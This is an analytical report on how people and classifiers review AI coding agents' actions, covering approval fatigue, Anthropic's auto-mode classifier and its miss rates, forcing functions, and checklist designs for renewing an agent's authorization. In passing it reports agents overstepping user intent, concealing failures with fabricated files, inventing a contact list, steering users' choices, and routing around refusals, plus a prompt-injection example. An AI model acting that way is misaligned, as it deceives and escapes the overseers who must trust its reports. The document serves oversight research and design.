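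If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The two checks were not independent. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses, and the chance of catching 6 or fewer would have been under 1%. The most likely reason is that some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous, just as an inconspicuous green light was hard for both Helios pilots to notice.

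However, this dependence lowered the pair's catch rate only slightly, from about 90.5% with fully independent checks to 89.6%. The larger problem is that the testers caught so little. A reviewer who found half of the classifier's misses would have raised the total to 94.5%.

The result also depends on whether the classifier or the human makes the final decision. If the classifier had only advised the testers, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937 commands it flagged. In auto mode, when the classifier blocks a command, the agent normally looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Unlike the testers, that user knows the classifier has been blocking commands and may read more carefully, though the experiment did not test this.

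### What practitioners report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their permission decisions and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about prompts. Asked how they handle requests, with more than one answer allowed, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

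About 77% of them said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is sensible if people recognize risky requests, but most of Anthropic's testers did not, even though the planted commands were clearly dangerous. People may also overstate how careful they are, as the Dallas crew probably did when they testified about the flap gauges.

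Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code stays in the project, where colleagues will read it, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

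Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Heavy users of agents may both hear of more incidents and answer more prompts, so knowing about incidents may not have made anyone careless. But it evidently did not make them careful enough to reverse the pattern, which counts against plans to cure approval fatigue with warnings.

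Neither survey followed people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did, but it studied a slower kind of approval, the review of changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. It compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 repeat reviewers, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last.

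The agents might have improved, which would make approving more of their code reasonable. Yu and colleagues consider habituation likelier because comments fell as approvals rose, but better code would also need fewer comments. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly changed with the calendar date. Better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. Over roughly the same period, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Even so, experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer tasks and so received better code. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't determine which explanation is right.

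### What the prompt leaves out

Even an attentive reader would misjudge some prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The harm was confirmed in 158 reports, and the rest described possible attacks or flaws. Agents overwrote source code, wiped whole drives and leaked passwords.

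The researchers counted the user's review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give them enough information to judge by. Some reports fall into both groups.

In one of their examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a single line of code that tested whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, made the replacement and searched for the result. A short command can be just as opaque. The routine-looking "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in setup.py, and the prompt doesn't show the file's contents.

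We can't tell from these counts how often prompts fail, because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents damage. The counts suggest a limit to what better wording could achieve, since a user who has switched the prompts off will not see it. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because frequent prompts that contain little information drive people to allow everything.

### Automated review as the default

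Anthropic responded by taking the routine decision away from the user. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By late November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, its descriptions of the commands or the contents of files it has read. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The permission prompt, by contrast, shows the user the description "Run the test suite" above the command, which primes the user much as hearing the first nurse's calculation primes the second.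 In this respect the classifier checks the agent more independently than the user does. But the classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may share weaknesses that a person would not have.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In the actions it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. It also concluded that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who checked every action, though the August experiment suggests that few people do.

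The classifier must also let harmless commands through, since blocking everything would catch every dangerous one. In the earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop about 89 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly four blocks in five would be false alarms. A user who had to review every block would soon learn that it was usually right to allow the action.

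Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he points out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

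In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode, so the test shows that the models resist these attacks but reveals little about what the classifier adds.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation and gave an example he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A software package tells the agent to download a helper program before running the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. The command looks like ordinary setup, so a human reviewer would probably approve it too. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do serious damage, so less depends on anyone's approval.

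### Better prompts or fewer

Others have tried to improve the prompt itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, without mentioning that it built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four prompts, made 12 decisions each:

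| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

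The fullest prompt more than halved unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the groups were too small to be sure. The fullest prompt also doubled the time per decision, increased workload and led people to refuse a few more harmless requests. For a developer who sees 100 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt would add up to 28 minutes. That is a strong motive to switch the prompts off, so a prompt this demanding is practical only if it appears rarely.

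Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look for unsafe ones. Even with the barest prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. The tasks differed, but expectation bias would produce a gap in this direction. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

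Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them read the rest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight routine actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. The first group approved 40% of the overstepping actions, and the second 46%.

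A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment can't show what effect sparing people hundreds of prompts would have. Some of the oversteps were also minor, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and users may have welcomed them, so the answers partly reflect taste, as they did with the rejected plans.

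Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' main concern is whether they can undo an action, which suggests another way to decide which prompts are worth keeping. They recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and give stronger warnings when it isn't. Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system makes more actions reversible by holding an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can then work without asking, and the user reviews the actual changes at the end instead of guessing at each command's effects beforehand. Only irreversible actions, such as reading a password, still need approval in advance.

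In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using this system noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job. The system still held these changes for the user's final review, but they would take effect if the user missed them there.

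## Making reviewers think before they approve: experiments outside the cockpit

Even when an agent's changes are held for final review, someone still has to review them properly. A cognitive forcing function may help by adding a step that makes a person form or state a judgment before accepting a machine's proposal. A cockpit challenge has much the same purpose. Researchers have tried such steps in tasks involving meal photographs, writing plans and psychiatric emergencies, usually in a single session. Studies of security warnings and airport baggage screening instead examine how to keep people paying attention after many uneventful repetitions.

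### Deciding before the AI does

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations. On a quarter of the scored questions, it failed to recognize the main ingredient and suggested replacing something else.

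Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions:

- They answered alone first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

For comparison, some participants had no AI at all. The results for picking the right ingredient were:

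| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance, meaning agreement with incorrect AI suggestions, from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had never seen a suggestion. Measured on the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

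The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering alone first to a 30-second wait. Answering alone first is the closest of the three to an independent check, like a second nurse working out a dose before hearing the first nurse's figure.

Accuracy over all questions barely changed, so the forcing functions must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that correct answers on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. On these rough figures, forcing functions cause more mistakes than they prevent if the AI is wrong less than about one time in five. They could still be worthwhile for approving an agent's actions, where letting a dangerous command through usually does far more harm than refusing a harmless one.

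Participants rated the forced versions more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, although neither difference was significant. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its approval screen by user preference might therefore choose the less safe one.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait improved from 2% to 11% on the complete decision. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. Both groups improved by about the same amount at picking the ingredient alone. The forcing functions may therefore help most people with a simple check but only some with a harder one.

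### Questioning an AI's plan

Approving one ingredient is much simpler than approving an agent's multi-step plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on written plans. Their 214 participants worked through five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI model supplied a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant extra steps.

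After a first look, each participant did one of four things before giving a final judgment:

- **Assumptions** (45 people): they picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI must have assumed in proposing it, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if** (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both** (59 people): they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
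- **None** (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".

The researchers then read each participant's written feedback to see whether it identified the flaw. The assumptions group overlooked flaws least often and the what-if group most often. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". The paper's summary describes the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but the feedback results show only that it did better than the what-if question.

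A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and between participants, gave the opposite order, with the assumptions group having less than half the "Proceed" group's odds of giving accurate feedback. In that analysis, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, although the raw figures show the reverse. Both contradictions would disappear if the labels for accurate and inaccurate feedback had been swapped in the analysis, in which case the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. The paper does not mention such a mix-up, so the result remains unclear.

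The group sizes are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started out about equal in size, but dropouts left the assumptions group with 15 fewer people than the "Proceed" group. If the least patient people dropped out, those who remained would have looked more careful regardless of which question they answered.

The questions added little to users' overall workload, which did not differ significantly between the groups. People found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together, but they rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone. The pair was no better at exposing flaws.

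Twelve other people thought aloud while working with the assumptions question, with the what-if question and with no question. Five had begun by reading mainly the draft, and the questions sent such readers back to steps of the plan they had not examined. Participants also returned to the source material. A good checklist item redirects a pilot's eyes in the same way, and this may be a more reliable benefit than any deeper reasoning the questions were meant to produce.

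### When thinking harder does not help

Forcing functions have also failed. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none reduced the effect of the bias on people's decisions, and that they failed particularly among participants low in need for cognition.

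One likely reason is that participants could not check the answer. In the meal task, anyone who looked carefully at the photograph could see the bread or rice that the AI had overlooked. A violence-risk recommendation comes with no such evidence. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a similar task, in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and had to send either medical help or the police. Each summary described a man in crisis, whose race and religion the researchers varied at random. Sending the police might be defensible in any one case, so thinking longer about a single call would not reveal the bias, which is visible only when someone compares many calls.

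In that experiment, changing the form of the advice did help. When the AI recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts followed its bias. When it only flagged a risk of violence and left the action to them, their decisions were as unbiased as without AI. This change removed the recommendation people would otherwise have accepted, rather than adding a step before they accepted it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using a simulated AI that suggested the exit of a maze. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where following the explanation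 took much less effort than solving the maze. Making explanations easier to check also reduced over-reliance, as did paying people more for correct answers.

This theory explains much of the mixed record. A forcing function makes it harder to avoid thinking, but it does little to make the answer easier to find. It should work best when people who are made to stop can quickly work out whether an answer is right. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fits this pattern. In its two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar, both tasks in which people can test a proposed answer. Showing them only part of the AI's explanation reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with showing none. But according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution reduced it further, so making people fill in the gaps was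 not the main benefit.

The theory does not account for reviewers who could easily check a command but may not bother because the last 200 were harmless. In these experiments, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored meals and in three of the five writing plans, which was often enough to keep people suspicious. None of them shows whether a forcing function would still work if the AI were wrong once in 1,000 times.

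People can also work hard at checking the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a review screen that spells out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. A pilot's checklist prevents this kind of mistake by naming the instrument that shows the answer, whereas reviewers who are only asked to "verify" must work out for themselves what would count as evidence.

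Even requiring a written answer may add nothing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave 150 people two conversations with an AI system that tried to steer their choices, for example toward a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without a warning, people went along with the steering 71.7% of the time. A separate program that warned them at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other rates. The experiment gives designers no reason to assume that a more laborious warning works better, though with about 30 people in each group, it could have missed a modest effect of the written reply in either direction.

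Medicine has used these methods for longer, with equally mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist for questioning one's own reasoning improved medical students' diagnoses in written cases. In another study, training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. The first group had the checklist in front of them as they decided, while the trained students had to remember to apply what they had learned. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that steps taken during a decision work better than training beforehand.

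### Warnings that people stop seeing

None of the forcing experiments lasted long enough to show whether the step itself becomes a habit. The best evidence on this comes from computer security warnings, which people also see many times and nearly always dismiss without harm. Psychologists call a weakening response to something repeated "habituation". Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply at the second showing of a warning and kept falling with later ones.

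The same researchers designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. Some of them followed people for longer in *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), first scanning participants' brains and tracking their eyes on each day of a five-day working week. They report, in a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), that attention to an unchanging warning fell quickly within each session and only partly recovered by the next day, so it still declined over the week. Attention to the changing warning held up significantly better, although that warning had only four variations.

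They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people received permission warnings. People who saw standard warnings heeded them much less by the end. Among those who saw the changing warnings, compliance fell more slowly and remained high throughout.

Three weeks is short compared with years of checklists or approvals, and compliance was already falling. The number of repetitions also matters. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see each of four designs 25 times on the first day. The overnight recovery suggests that spacing requests out helps, but the researchers measured only a one-day gap.

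The safe response to a security warning is usually to stop, so it helps when people heed warnings more often. But most approval requests should be approved, and a new color or layout doesn't help reviewers identify the ones that shouldn't be. Changing the layout also loses an advantage of the cockpit card, where each item is always in the same place and a practiced reader can find it at once.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings, even when they could consciously tell the two apart. Changing how the warning looked, or how people had to respond to it, reduced the effect. If an important approval uses the same box and button as 100 trivial ones, people will probably respond to it out of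 the habits they formed on those.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments with "attractors", features meant to force attention onto the one fact that matters. Some only highlighted the key text, such as the name of the company offering the software. Others briefly blocked the risky option and directed users to that text, for instance by making them move the mouse across it or retype it. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the blocking kind made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

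Retyping a company's name is like saying a value aloud during a checklist. It has a similar weakness, because a person can copy the name letter by letter without asking whether it is the right one.

A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), tested the effect of repetition. The researchers had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, then changed its text to see who noticed. With no attractor, the share who noticed after heavy repetition was about a third of the share after light repetition. Attractors that delayed people still helped more of them notice the change. But all the repetitions took place within one session, so the experiment shows that blocking the button still helps after minutes of repetition, and leaves months of repetition untested.

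### Planting false weapons

Airport security counters monotony differently, by sometimes giving screeners something to find. Screeners watch X-ray images for hours, and almost no bag contains a bomb or a gun. A system called threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the weapon, the system displays a message that it was fictitious, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener clears the bag, the system displays a message that they missed the weapon.

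People overlook rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and more readily answer "nothing there", so they miss more targets even though the targets are no harder to see.

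Some of these misses may be hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that volunteers rarely missed rare targets if they could go back and correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that this option did not solve the problem in more complicated searches that resembled baggage screening. An "undo" button would therefore let reviewers correct a slip of the finger, but it would not help if they stopped looking too soon.

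Planted items can counteract the effect of rarity. In another set of experiments from 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of searching in which targets were common and every answer got feedback. The volunteers then found targets more reliably during longer stretches in which they were rare. The bursts made people more willing to report a target without improving their eyesight, so false alarms also increased. An organization that plants dangerous requests among its approvals should expect reviewers to refuse more harmless ones.

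This is good laboratory evidence, but evidence from airports is harder to get because authorities usually keep their detection rates secret. Comparing airports with and without the system would also be difficult, since they differ in equipment, training and staff.

Planted items can also measure whether a particular person is still looking, which no forcing function can do. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer would see 50 dangerous requests in about 50,000, and nobody might ever learn about the ones the reviewer missed. If one request in every 50 is planted, the same reviewer sees 50 planted requests in 2,500, and the correct answer to each is known. Fifty items are enough to distinguish fairly reliably between someone who catches 80% of them and someone who catches 50%. Anthropic's coding study used a single planted command, so it could give only an average for the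 whole group.

The usual objection is that screeners learn to recognize the planted weapons. An inserted image may have unnaturally sharp edges or stick out beyond the side of the bag, and pictures from a small library soon repeat. A screener who has learned these signs will score well on the planted weapons and may still miss real ones. The high score is then harmful, because managers take it as proof that the checking works. Larger libraries and more realistic images make this less likely, but managers can't tell from the system's own figures whether it has happened.

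Undercover tests with real objects can show whether a checkpoint catches real threats. In June 2015, ABC News reported that US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had worked with projected images for years. The results show that frequent practice on one kind of planted item does not guarantee that the checkpoint as a whole will catch a real threat. They do not prove that screeners had learned to spot the projected images rather than real threats, because the tests also covered body scanners and searches by hand, where nobody projects false weapons.

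A planted item can also cause trouble if people mistake it for a real one. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport reported what looked like a bomb. It was only an image in the software, but the message identifying it as a test did not appear. Officials cleared the security area and searched for the device for about two hours.

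## The cockpit formats applied to renewing an AI system's authorization

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers. The agent installs updates, moves work between machines, makes backups and deletes old ones to free space. It stops unless an engineer renews its authorization every four hours, which makes six renewals a day and 2,190 a year. An engineer who works 220 shifts a year, with two renewals per shift, answers 440 of them. If the right answer is "no" once in 1,000 renewals, that engineer will face a renewal that should be refused about once every two years.

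Tonight the right answer is "no", because the backup program ran without an error but wrote an empty file. The agent's report lists the backup as complete, and the agent will soon delete the older copies, leaving the company with no backup. This example and its costs are invented so that each format can be tested on the same fault.

### One click

In the simplest version, the engineer sees the agent's report and a button marked "Renew". An engineer who approves by reflex will go unnoticed, because pressing the button requires no knowledge of the servers. Each renewal takes about ten seconds, or six hours a year in total.

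Locomotives have long had a similar device, a vigilance system that applies the brakes if the driver shows no activity. On the BHP ore trains at Port Hedland in Western Australia, a light flashes if the driver has touched no control for 70 seconds, a tone sounds at 75, and the emergency brake comes on at 90. Pressing a button resets the timer. ATSB's *Low-speed collision between trains MO5519A and MO5519B* (2024), a report by Australia's transport investigators, describes how one of these trains ran into the back of another. The driver acknowledged four alerts in the last four and a quarter minutes before the collision, the final one 14 seconds before impact, but was not aware of doing so and did not remember it afterwards.

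The driver had been sleeping badly and was on a fourth consecutive night shift, so the case shows what a drowsy person can do but may not apply to a bored one. A reviewer at four in the morning may be just as drowsy. After a 1997 collision in New South Wales, *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) examined a system that crews had to acknowledge every 60 seconds, and concluded that they could do so largely automatically, without conscious attention.

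The Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the US rail regulator, reported some contrary evidence. In simulator trials, researchers looked for a decline in train engineers' responsiveness to repeated alerts and did not observe one. But the trials were short and involved few engineers, so they can't show the effect of years of alerts.

After the Port Hedland collision, BHP proposed random intervals between alerts and different inputs for consecutive resets, to prevent people from responding by muscle memory. The company in the example could likewise vary the time of the renewal and move the button. The engineer would have to find the button each time, but could still press it without knowing anything about the backup.

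Measuring attention directly is also difficult. In *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested a camera on nine locomotive engineers in a simulator, and eye-tracking glasses on five of them. The camera lost their faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, and the glasses lost one engineer's pupils for five minutes. Neither system gave data reliable enough for continuous monitoring.

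A one-click renewal does protect against the case where the responsible engineer has left the company and nobody has taken over, because the system shuts down when nobody clicks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends time limits on agents, which similarly shut an agent down if the agent that supervised it has gone.

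### Do-verify: checking the work against another source

In the do-verify version, the agent works for four hours and the engineer then checks a few critical items before renewing. As on a good cockpit card, each line names the place where the answer is:

| Item | What the engineer reports | Where the engineer looks |
|---|---|---|
| Newest backup | its time and size | the storage provider's own screen |
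| Administrator accounts | how many, and any new ones | the login system |
| Spending since the last renewal | the amount | the cloud provider's bill |
| Failed customer requests | the percentage | an outside monitoring service |

The agent must not be able to write to any of these sources. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, for example by fabricating files. A false record can also arise without any plan to conceal. Reid and colleagues describe four AI agents organizing an event in mid-2025. One invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was none.

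The person answering the backup item must therefore state the file's size. If asked only whether tonight's file exists, they could truthfully answer "yes" even if the backup had failed. The position of a landing gear handle likewise proves only that somebody moved it, not that the gear moved.

An engineer who looks at the storage screen will see a size of zero, but one who answers by reflex can still enter the usual figures for all four items. The engineer doesn't remember setting anything, as a pilot does after a flow, but has learned from every earlier renewal to expect that the backup is fine.

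Reviews of finished work seem to become routine too. Among the code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, the more a person's approvals rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.56). Either habit or better code could explain that pattern.

At five minutes per renewal, this check takes about 183 hours a year. Its main weakness is timing, because even a perfect check comes too late if the agent deleted the old copies an hour earlier.

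### Challenge-do-verify: asking before what cannot be undone

The company can require the agent to get an engineer's approval before each irreversible action, such as deleting the last good backup. Restarting a server would not require it. The agent names one action, the engineer checks the conditions for it and approves, the agent acts, and the engineer confirms the result before the agent proposes another.

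The request should show what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues criticize approval prompts for showing commands instead of their effects on files. An engineer could easily approve a deletion command by mistake if it looks the same every night. A request that reads "After this, the newest usable backup will be: none" is much harder to approve by mistake, provided the storage system, not the agent, fills in "none".

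An engineer can still approve the deletion by reflex, but has fewer chances to form that reflex if such requests are rare. The FAA similarly wants this format for emergency checklists, which crews seldom use. The format takes little of the engineer's time but makes the agent wait, possibly overnight. The company can avoid much of this waiting by keeping deleted backups for a week, so that the deletion is reversible and the next do-verify check can catch a mistake.

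A refusal also has to limit what the agent can do. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that, after several refusals, the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. When the engineer refuses the deletion, the system should therefore withdraw the agent's permission to delete backups by any route.

### A value that the engineer must read and type

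In another version, the button works only after the engineer types a number from a display that the agent can't alter. A separate program could restore each backup on a spare machine and display the number of customer orders in it. That number changes constantly, and nobody can know it without looking, as with the cabin pressure reading that Dismukes and Berman proposed for pilots. The size of the backup would be a poor choice because it hardly changes from day to day.

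The idea of requiring a little thought is old on the railways. In August 1990, two freight trains collided near Sugar Valley, Georgia, killing three people. The engineer of one had probably reset his alerter without being fully awake, perhaps by touching the wiper switch. NTSB (1991) asked the industry to study an alerter that "requires cognitive responses" to reset it.

Dattel, Popkin and Pollard later tested such an alerter in *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (2002). They gave four students a conventional alerter in one session and a simple thinking task in the other. With the thinking task, the students closed their eyes less during the night sessions and reacted faster during the day. Four students is a very small sample, and an alert person has not necessarily looked at the right thing. Typing the order count would at least bring the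 engineer to the right display.

Tonight, the display shows zero orders. An engineer acting on reflex could copy the zero and press "Renew", just as people can retype a company's name without asking whether it is the right one. The company could have the program reject a zero, but a program that can recognize a wrong value doesn't need a person to type it. The typed number therefore shows only that somebody read the display. Requiring it can still be worthwhile if the display also shows things that no program is checking.

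An extra minute per renewal adds up to about 37 hours a year, but the annoyance may do more harm than the lost time. According to the NTSB, earlier alerters had interfered with train engineers' work, and the engineers often tampered with the devices. A software engineer could get around the renewal step by taking a few minutes to write a script that reads the display and types the number.

### Sensed items, with only the judgments left over

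If software can check the backup, the accounts and the spending, the company can make them sensed items, like the flaps line on the Boeing 777's checklist. Each line turns green when its independent source gives an acceptable value, and the button stays inactive until all these lines are green. Tonight the backup line would stay incomplete whatever the engineer did, so this is the first version that stops a reviewer who approves purely by reflex from renewing.

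Coding agents already have checks of this kind. Anthropic explains that before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier in auto mode receives the current state of the project's files, so that it can take into account what the command would destroy. Anthropic's documentation also states that Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. The take-off warning at Detroit, by contrast, was silent both when all was well and when it had no power. A renewal screen should follow Claude Code's example and treat a missing reading as a failed check.

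The engineer still has to answer the questions that sensor readings can't settle. For example, the agent might propose during the next four hours to move customer records to a cheaper data center in another country, and no reading can show whether the company should accept that.

An engineer can still say yes to such a question by reflex, and the green lines above it may make a yes feel safer than it is. The simulator studies of sensed checklists suggest that people will look less at whatever the software covers, so a fault that nobody wrote a check for may get through more easily than before. The engineer spends less time, but somebody has to build the checks, test them and update them whenever the servers change.

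### A second reviewer who has not seen the first answer

The company could also ask two engineers and renew only if both agree. Each should answer without seeing the other's reply, because the hospital studies suggest that a check adds little when the checker already knows the first person's answer. Suppose each engineer would catch a given fault 17% of the time. Two engineers working independently would catch it 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²), but if the second only confirmed the first's answer, the rate would stay at 17%.

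Two engineers can each click "Renew" by reflex without conferring. At Sugar Valley, the NTSB also faulted the train engineer's three crewmates. The conductor had not monitored him, and the brakeman and flagman had not told him to stop the train.

The second engineer adds most when looking at different evidence from the first. If both read the agent's report, both will see the backup described as complete, but if one looks only at the storage screen, their answers will conflict and they will have to find out why. Adding a second person to a five-minute check doubles the staff time to about 365 hours a year, much of it at night, so it makes more sense to reserve the second engineer for the few irreversible actions.

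### Why fewer requests are not enough

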